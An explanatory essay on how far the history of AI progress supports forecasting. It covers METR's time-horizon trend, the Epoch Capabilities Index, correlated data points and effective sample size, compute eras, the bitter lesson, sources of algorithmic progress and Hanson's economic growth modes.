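# The history of AI progress as evidence for forecasting: how many data points there are and how far they support extrapolation

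## What does it mean to forecast AI from its own history?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast some quantity has grown and assuming that it will keep growing at that rate. A much-discussed example came in March 2025 from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of software tasks the best systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued and the results carried over to real work, AI systems would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

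The arithmetic behind the forecast is simple. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 39 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is about 257 times as long. That is about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256). At 218 days per doubling, eight doublings take about 4.8 years, which puts the month-long task in the autumn of 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% confidence interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Models released since then have been ahead of the trend line.

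The same calculation shows that such a forecast depends almost entirely on the slope of the trend and whether it lasts, and very little on the starting level. If METR had overstated o1's ability by a factor of two, correcting the mistake would add one doubling and delay the forecast date by 0.6 years. But if the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years.

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Each data point on METR's chart is one model, plotted by release date on the horizontal axis and measured ability on the vertical axis. METR draws its line only through frontier models, meaning those that set a new record on the measure when they came out. A disappointing release therefore never lowers the line, and a run of them appears only as a gap between points.

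Extrapolation goes wrong at a trend break, which is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Sevilla and others that the amount of computation developers use to train AI systems began to grow faster around 2010. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated training computation for years afterwards.

A forecaster who extends a trend line also chooses a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable to the present one. METR used six years of language models. Another forecaster might use other technologies that grew exponentially, such as computer chips. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, held for more than 50 years, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted in April 2026. A sceptic might use earlier waves of enthusiasm about AI, several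 of which ended in disappointment.

### What forecasters extend

Forecasters use data series that measure different things. Some track inputs, especially training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Kwa and colleagues report an estimate by Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. For the leading language models since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, they give a doubling time of six to ten months and a total increase of at least 10,000 times. Forecasters can count compute in the same unit in any decade, but it measures what developers put in. To predict what a model will be able to do, they need a second argument linking compute to capability.

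Benchmark scores measure ability more directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. But benchmarks saturate, which means that the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says this usually takes one to three years. Its published scores on three mathematics benchmarks show how it happens. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong secondary-school students, and FrontierMath contains problems up to research level.

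| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

No column shows a long trend. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored near the maximum on GSM8K, while the competition problems were still too hard to measure its ability. A forecaster who had only the second column would have seen almost no progress for over a year, then a large jump, then scores levelling off near the maximum.

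The way people build benchmarks makes this worse. Kwa and colleagues note that designers often select questions that current models fail, so scores on a new test start near zero for reasons that have little to do with how hard the questions are for people. Scores on one test also don't help much in predicting scores on the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a blog post on METR's study, gives the example of somebody looking at speech recognition scores in 2013, who might well have guessed the scores for 2015 but had no way to foresee that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

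Most forecasters now use composite measures, which place many tests or tasks on a single scale wide enough to cover both GPT-2 and current models. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) matter most for what follows, and their scales are built in quite different ways.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. It does not measure how long the model can work unattended. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete.

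The 2025 paper started with a collection of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, a model has to pick out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In one of the longest, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes a person about eight hours.

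METR then times professionals, whom it pays to attempt the tasks and who have about five years' experience on average. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. Where METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. This is common for the longest tasks, so the human times are least certain at the end of the range from which forecasters have to extrapolate. METR (2026), announcing an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

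Next the models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times now, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Longer tasks go worse. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to describe how the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

h and β are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The same curve also gives an 80% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter, though it grew at almost the same rate.

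A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having even odds on each. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, to get the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A later version of the paper, which includes OpenAI's o3, puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

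Release dates enter only at this last step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress this point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, their reanalysis of METR's data on 26 AI systems. Fitting the horizons does not push them towards exponential growth, so the straight line is a real finding. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told the New York Times, "We definitely weren't expecting it to be such a clear trend".

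It is less clear what a given distance on the chart means. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and climbs almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. When they plotted their own estimates of each system's ability, without converting them into minutes, the result nearly coincided with METR's series after rescaling, so their criticism casts more doubt on human time as a unit than on the trend.

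Saturation affects this method too. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in its progress report for February it described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks

The ECI uses models' existing scores on many benchmarks, rather than the time humans take on tasks, to infer both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. These estimates depend on each other, because a model counts as capable if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models score badly on it. The ECI therefore estimates them all at once, as examiners have long done to compare pupils who sat different exams.

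Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation, another logistic curve. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope that differs from benchmark to benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Since every benchmark shares some models with others, two models can receive comparable values of C without ever having taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks for a more recent edition.

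Epoch AI's capability scores have no natural unit, so it fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the scale to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals, and a ten-point gap need not represent the same difference in ability at the bottom as at the top.

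The index allows a rough check on how long benchmarks stay useful. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points for its expected score to rise from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, an equally difficult machine-learning benchmark, it needs about 35. The two anchor models differ by 20 points and came out less than 14 months apart. At that pace, ARC-AGI stays useful for about nine months and WeirdML for about two years, roughly in line with Epoch AI's figure of one to three years.

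Like METR, Ho and colleagues left release dates out of the fit, then found that the frontier followed a straight line when plotted over time. They extended the line three years, to October 2028, and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks. The 95% interval ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a more than tenfold range.

### What a trend line leaves open

The method has spread well beyond the organisations that devised it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits a line to METR's time horizons, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, and extends the line to a working year of 2,000 hours. That is at least seven doublings beyond the longest horizon in its data. Whether it is reasonable to extrapolate that far depends on two questions that we can't answer from the chart alone.

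METR's suite has 228 tasks and each model makes about a thousand attempts, but the 2025 trend line was fitted to only about a dozen frontier models, six or seven of them from 2024 and 2025. METR (2026), in notes on the method's limits, puts the uncertainty of a single model's horizon at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and the errors of different models are correlated, because an easy batch of tasks raises every model's measured horizon. A data point is independent if its deviation from the trend can't be predicted from the other points, so a dozen models may amount to fewer than a dozen independent observations.

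Extending the trend requires choosing a growth rate, and that choice depends on a view of what drives the growth and how long it can go on. With its enlarged task suite, METR found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. (METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat.) Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in that release, five doublings short of a working month. Five doublings take 2.7 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.2 years at the fastest. Kwa and colleagues wrote that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether test results carry over to real tasks, but their interval of late 2028 to early 2031 includes neither source.

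## What counts as an independent data point?

METR's chart draws on tens of thousands of attempts at tasks, but its trend line passes through only a dozen or so models, nearly all from two companies. Either number could be the right sample size, depending on the question a forecaster is asking.

| Level | Count | What the count bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | about 35,000 | How reliably a given model does a given task |
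| Tasks | 228 | How long one model's time horizon is |
| Task families | 79 | How much that horizon would change with other tasks |
| Record-setting models | 15 | How fast the frontier has moved |
| Model lines | about 7 | How far the pace depended on a few designs |
| Fields of work | 1 | Whether other kinds of work show the same trend |

The counts come from two editions of METR's data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reanalysed the trend using 15 record-setting models out of the 28 that METR had tested. The figures for attempts, tasks and families describe the newer data that Nguyen and Fithian used, which cover 26 systems with roughly six attempts per task.

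### Attempts, tasks and families

A model that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so repeated attempts add little information beyond the first. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent and the standard fitted curve were correct, the attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts, but this happened in 83% of them.

Tasks overlap too. In one family in METR's suite, the tasks are to construct crosswords, and a model that can build a 3-by-3 crossword has a good chance of building a 5-by-5 one. Families range from 1 to 20 tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Nguyen and Fithian are stricter when they compare rival curves. They hold out whole families, so that curves aren't tested on near copies of the tasks used to fit them,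 and they calculate their margins of error from 79 observations rather than 228.

All this matters most for the horizon of a single model. In a March 2026 note, METR called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of statistical method. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 tasks METR has made public. METR traced the difference to high scores on RE-Bench, which contributes just five machine-learning research problems.

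### Calculating an effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. Suppose that n observations fall into groups of c, that any two members of a group correlate at ρ, and that the groups are independent of one another. If each observation has variance σ², the average of one group has variance σ²(1 + (c − 1)ρ)/c. Averaging over all n/c groups brings this down to σ²(1 + (c − 1)ρ)/n. The average of independent observations would have variance σ² divided by their number, so the equivalent number is

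effective n = n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

Every observation counts in full when ρ is 0, but only the number of groups counts when ρ is 1, because the members of each group are then copies of each other. METR's weighting of task families is a rough version of the same correction. It counts a family of 16 tasks as four, which is right if ρ is 0.2, because 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4.

Observations made over time often follow a different pattern, called serial correlation, in which each one resembles its neighbour and the resemblance fades with distance. If neighbours correlate at ρ, observations two steps apart at ρ², and so on, then for a long series

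effective n = n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Both formulas apply to an average and are only a rough guide to the precision of a slope. For one common kind of error, they greatly understate that precision, as the next part explains.

### Why successive models are not independent

Of the 15 record-setting models that Ge and colleagues list, 11 come from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from xAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so 14 of the 15 come from OpenAI or people who used to work there. Some models appear twice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is listed in its original version and in an update from four months later, and o1 is listed as a preview and as a finished product. Grouped by name, the 15 models fall into about seven lines: GPT-2, GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, OpenAI's o-series, GPT-5, Claude and Grok.

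Even different lines have a lot in common. Developers train on overlapping text from the web, buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire each other's staff and copy whatever works. They also build new models from old ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through a problem in steps before answering, and within months its competitors were selling reasoning models too. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the base model's ability. If they are right, the same advance accounts for part of the height of roughly half the points on the chart.

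Suppose, for example, that the 15 models form three groups of five, and that the deviations of any two models in the same group have a correlation of 0.6. The effective sample size is then 15/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 4.4. Fitting a straight line requires estimating two parameters, its level and its slope, which leaves the equivalent of about 2.4 observations for judging how well the line fits.

A serial correlation of 0.6 gives a similar answer. The long-series approximation gives 15 × 0.4/1.6 = 3.75 effective observations, while the exact figure for 15 observations is 4.3. The value of 0.6 is an assumption, and 15 points are too few to estimate it well. With three groups of five, a within-group correlation of 0.2 would give 8.3 effective observations, and a correlation of 0.9 would give 3.3.

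METR's measurements add another link between models, because every model is tested on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that two models' success rates across tasks correlate at about 0.7 on average, partly because long tasks are hard for all models. After they adjusted for task length and model ability, a correlation of 0.38 remained. Some tasks are easier for most models than their length suggests.

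This kind of shared error has little effect on the trend. An easy batch of tasks that doubled every horizon would shift the whole line upwards without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any particular model. Shared errors also partly cancel in comparisons between two models, but METR cautions in its notes on the method's limits that there is still little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

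Errors that affect only one end of the chart are more harmful, because they change the slope of the line. The same notes report that Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, sees this risk in the longer tasks, most of which have only estimated times. If the estimates are too high, recent models look better than they should and older ones are unaffected. METR replies that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even a sizeable error would change the long-run doubling time only slightly. This is correct, because a factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If METR had overstated the longest tasks by a factor of two, it would have counted one doubling too many and overstated the growth rate by about 8%. But a fit to a single recent year covers only a few doublings, so the same error could account for much of an apparent acceleration.

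### What happens when only record-setters count

METR includes only record-setting models in its trend because it wants to know what the best available system can do. But every measured time horizon contains some luck, and good luck makes a model more likely to set a record.

Measurement error inflates the scores of record-setting models more when more models compete. Suppose five equally able models come out at about the same time, with independent measurement errors that are within a factor of two in 95% of cases. The highest-scoring of the five will then score about 50% above its true horizon on average, or 0.6 of a doubling. A model without competitors gets no such boost on average. Developers release far more models now than in 2019, so choosing record-setters raises the recent end of the trend line more than the early end and makes the slope steeper.

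This hardly matters over the whole record. Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly 12 doublings, so an extra 0.6 doublings would raise the growth rate by about 5%. The true figure is probably lower, because models share much of their measurement error, and shared error doesn't help one model beat another. Luck can also work in the other direction. If an early model scores too high by luck, better models can fail to beat its score and be left off the chart.

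Because a series of records can only rise, selecting for records also produces a strong correlation with time, whatever the underlying process. Ge and colleagues cite METR's R² of 0.98 for its exponential fit, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. This shows that the points lie close to a line, but it is much weaker evidence that they are independent.

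An analyst can use the bootstrap to test how much a slope depends on particular models. The analyst draws 15 models at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, fits a line to them, and does this thousands of times. When some models repeat, others are left out, and GPT-2, the oldest, is missing from slightly more than a third of the draws. If the slope changes a lot without GPT-2, the bootstrap produces a wide range of slopes.

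An interval produced by resampling covers only the uncertainty in whatever was resampled. Kwa and colleagues calculate their interval for the doubling time by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts, so it accounts for uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks but treats the list of models as fixed. They resampled the models in a separate sensitivity analysis. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the models 10,000 times to produce its forecast bands, which, as the paper notes, leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks.

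Resampling a list of record-setters also cannot correct for the selection that produced it. An analyst would have to resample from all 28 models and pick out the records again each time. The ordinary bootstrap also treats models that come in groups as unrelated, because it draws them one at a time. The analyst could draw whole groups instead, but no resampling scheme can make up for having only three groups. One resample in nine would consist of the same group three times.

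### Do several trends count as several witnesses?

A forecaster with few models can also look for agreement between forecasting methods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) do this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their report for RAND, a policy research organisation, is titled *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and describes expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project computing power as independent methods. Forecasts from all three have moved towards earlier dates. The report treats this agreement as strengthening the signal, but warns that all of the methods have significant limitations.

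These methods are not fully independent. The experts who answer surveys and the people who trade on prediction markets see the same news and charts. If METR's results lead both groups to forecast earlier dates, treating their agreement as further evidence partly double-counts those results.

The measured trends in training compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon may not be independent either. All three have risen for years, but any two series that rise steadily will correlate, even if they are unrelated. A better test is whether the three series depart from their trends at the same times. If the departures correlated at 0.8 for each pair, the three trends would count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent trends.

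Agreement between overlapping analyses is still evidence, and it is stronger the less they share. Nguyen and Fithian closely matched METR's curve using METR's own data, so their result supports METR's arithmetic but cannot support its choice of tasks. The ECI uses many other benchmarks and a much larger set of models. If it also shows steady growth, the trend is unlikely to be an accident of METR's tasks.

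Kwa and colleagues ran this kind of check on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software. The time horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attribute the faster pace at least partly to the benchmark's time estimates, which appear to be too short for the easiest repairs. The check covered six models, all already in their main analysis, so it adds new tasks to the evidence but no new models.

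Compute raises a different problem because it is probably one of the causes of the other two trends. Kwa and colleagues expect that limits to the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, though better algorithms would make up part of the loss. To the extent that compute drives both the ECI and the time horizon, the three series are not independent evidence about future progress. If all three rise, AI is almost certainly improving, but none of them shows how long the growth in compute can continue.

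METR's main results come from software and closely related research, so the table counts only one field of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Adding more programming tasks would not have revealed that difference.

### What correlated points can still measure

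Defenders of the trend have a good reply to much of this. The estimate of the average rate of past growth depends on how long a period the points cover and how close they lie to the line. METR's data do well on both counts, even if the models are closely related.

METR's own work showed that the time span matters. In an exploratory analysis of nine models from 2023 and 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about six months, with very wide margins of error. The 2024 models alone gave about three months. To cover a longer period, the team wrote 66 very short tasks, most of which take a person a few seconds, so that it could measure GPT-2 and its successors before GPT-4.

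In a straight-line fit, the three models from before 2023 in Ge and colleagues' list supply 72% of the information about the slope, and the 12 later ones supply 28%, because the precision of the slope depends on the squared distance of each release date from the average date. This is a little concerning because the early measurements are rough. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR had to test close substitutes, and it gave GPT-2 a score of zero on the longer tasks without running them. But the overall growth is so large that rough measurements are good enough. METR points out that the slope is pretty similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. With the 15 release dates in the list, that sixfold difference would change the growth rate by about 13%.

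An R² of 0.98 implies that a typical model lies about half a doubling from the line. If those deviations were independent, 15 models would give a doubling time of 200 days with a 95% margin of error of about 15 days either way. If the models instead form three groups of five, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 within each group, the margin grows by a factor of at most √3.4, or about 1.8, to at most about 27 days. Even then, a forecaster can be confident that the horizon doubled roughly every six to eight months on average, rather than every twelve.

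That justifies using the points to estimate the average past rate on METR's tasks. Forecasting also requires evidence about how often the rate changes, and more models from the same period supply very little of it. Similarly, a driver who checks the speedometer a hundred times on one stretch of motorway learns the car's speed there but almost nothing about its speed after the next junction. How quickly forecast errors grow with distance is a separate problem.

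The reply also gives less support to claims about the recent past. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend over 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven frontier models. They suggest that developers may have sped up progress by training models to carry out long sequences of actions, and that this could be a one-time boost. If so, the results from all seven models would reflect the same event.

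## How many eras has AI progress had, and what can be inferred from so few?

A trend line describes progress within an era, a period in which one set of methods and one growth rate prevailed. Forecasting decades ahead also requires considering when the next era might begin, and the most direct evidence is how often eras have changed. Very few such changes have occurred, and analysts disagree about how many.

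### Eras of training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing AI progress into eras based on training compute. It estimates the compute used to train each of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and finds three growth rates.

| Era | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
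| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale systems, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The clearest break in the record is the arrival of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. At the new rate, training compute grew about 40-million-fold between 2010 and 2022, whereas it would have grown about 110-fold at the old rate. The exact starting date hardly matters, because Sevilla and colleagues get almost the same doubling times if they start the era in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

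The third era is much less certain. It runs alongside the second and consists of systems for which large companies used about a hundred times the usual amount of computation, such as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Sevilla and colleagues picked these systems out by eye, then chose a numerical cut-off to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. If they drop it, the 98 systems since 2010 follow a single trend, with computation doubling every 5.6 months. Among record-setting systems, growth is noticeably slower after 2015 if the data include two versions of AlphaGo, but about as fast as before if they are left out.

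Later data also count against a slower third era. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), which means doubling every 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0). Its doubling-time range lies entirely outside the interval Sevilla and colleagues calculated from their 16 large systems. The comparison isn't exact, because those 16 included game-playing programs, but Sevilla and colleagues had already suspected that the slowdown was noise.

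Short windows of data had misled earlier analysts. Amodei and Hernandez's doubling time of 3.4 months came from 15 systems. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer ones and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years since 2018. He based this on GPT-3 having needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Within four years, published estimates of the current doubling time had risen from 3.4 months to over two years, then fallen back down to about six months.

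### Where other measures put the breaks

Other measures change pace at different times. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, which suggests a slowdown around the start of 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so reasoning models may have begun a new era. METR's time horizons since 2019 fit a single line reasonably well, or two lines with a bend around 2024.

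AI progress since 2010 has had one era if measured by training compute and possibly two if measured by capability. Chip sales slowed at about the time measured capability began to rise faster, so a forecaster can't assume that a break in one series applies to the others. Only the compute series goes back far enough to include the change to deep learning.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use large amounts of computation had far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. He attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. In his account, researchers who build in their own expertise do better for a few years, until someone with a simpler method and far more computation overtakes them.

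His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play had similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods replaced methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, networks that learn from examples replaced features researchers had designed by hand.

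Four fields is a small sample, and these four are closely related. Chess and Go are both two-player board games in which each player sees the whole board. Speech recognition and vision switched to deep learning within a few years of each other, and AlphaGo later used the type of network that had succeeded in vision. All four fields benefited from the same fall in the price of computation. If the outcomes in each pair of fields had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6.

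Sutton also chose his cases after he knew how they had turned out. A fairer test would begin with a list of fields drawn up in advance, including some in which more computation might not help. Similarly, the economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling keeps succeeding but asks for which class of problems it does so. Sutton's claim is also hard to refute because it has no deadline. Where methods built on expert knowledge still work best today, computation might overtake them after another decade of cheaper chips.

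Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. A common objection to Sutton is that researchers still use human knowledge but now put it into the design of the networks. The networks that transformed computer vision, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. On this view, the four cases support a weaker conclusion than Sutton's, that researchers should build in less knowledge or knowledge of a different kind.

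The best evidence for Sutton's argument came after he wrote. Since 2019, developers have improved large language models, which were not one of his four cases, largely by training them with far more computation. This one success is stronger evidence than the four cases because he already knew how those had turned out.

But his explanation covers only part of what has happened since. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, while training compute has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the growth in compute, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest. Even if computation keeps getting cheaper at the same rate, growth in compute would slow sharply once budgets stopped rising.

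### How many innovations does algorithmic progress contain?

Algorithms have improved too. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that these improvements had cut the computation needed to train a language model to the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If that gain came from hundreds of small improvements, forecasters would have plenty of data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gain to its sources. They replaced components of a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same score. Most components changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate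 gains.

The Transformer, which processes whole passages at once, began replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, in 2017. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that even an early Transformer would have been 352 times more efficient than an LSTM.

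The second large gain came from a better rule for dividing computation between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Developers had followed a rule by Kaplan and others at OpenAI that favoured bigger models, until the "Chinchilla" study of 2022 showed that they should increase both in equal proportion. At 2023 computing budgets, this was a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted added a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied by the gain from the Transformer, these come to about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. The Transformer accounts for about 8.5 of the doublings, the Chinchilla rule for 1.9 and everything else for 1.4, so the first two supply 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale.

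If this is right, two events produced most of a trend that looks smooth. It looks smooth because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, and developers were increasing their training compute about fourfold a year. The measured gain would therefore have kept rising after 2017 even if nobody had invented anything else.

The choice of baseline can also create a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each word. As training budgets grow, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so there is no progress when measured against that baseline.

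The study also has a small sample. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their figure of 352 depends on extrapolating to training runs many thousands of times larger. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, which may explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold difference between their total and the 22,000-fold estimate. However, when they raised or lowered the measured difference in scaling between the two designs by 25%, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

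Even if the result holds, it helps little in predicting the next big innovation. If such innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate, two in 11 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of anywhere from one every 18 months to one every 45 years. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis also ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to use the history of the world economy to predict its next era from the previous ones. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output reaching back two million years. In the version he preferred, there are three growth modes. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is still moving towards an industrial mode with a doubling time of 6.3 years.

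Farming grew 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry grows 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson took a third ratio from biology. Before humans appeared, the largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. He divided industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio and calculated that a fourth growth mode would double the economy every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on the ratio used. He suggested that it might arrive within a century, possibly when computers replaced most human labour.

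The three answers agree closely, but they depend on the number of modes. Hanson also fitted a model with four modes, with a period of 58-year doublings between farming and an industrial mode with 15-year doublings. Both models have eight adjustable parameters and fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but with four modes the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson had given a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), while in a December 2000 version of Hanson's paper, he wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

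The date of the next mode is even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming mode, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson's paper appeared. Counting the doublings differently moves the date to 2067 or 2075.

Garfinkel (2020) argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the data are too poor to settle such questions. He mainly criticized a different theory, proposed by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. Garfinkel found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC apparently traced back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thought a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

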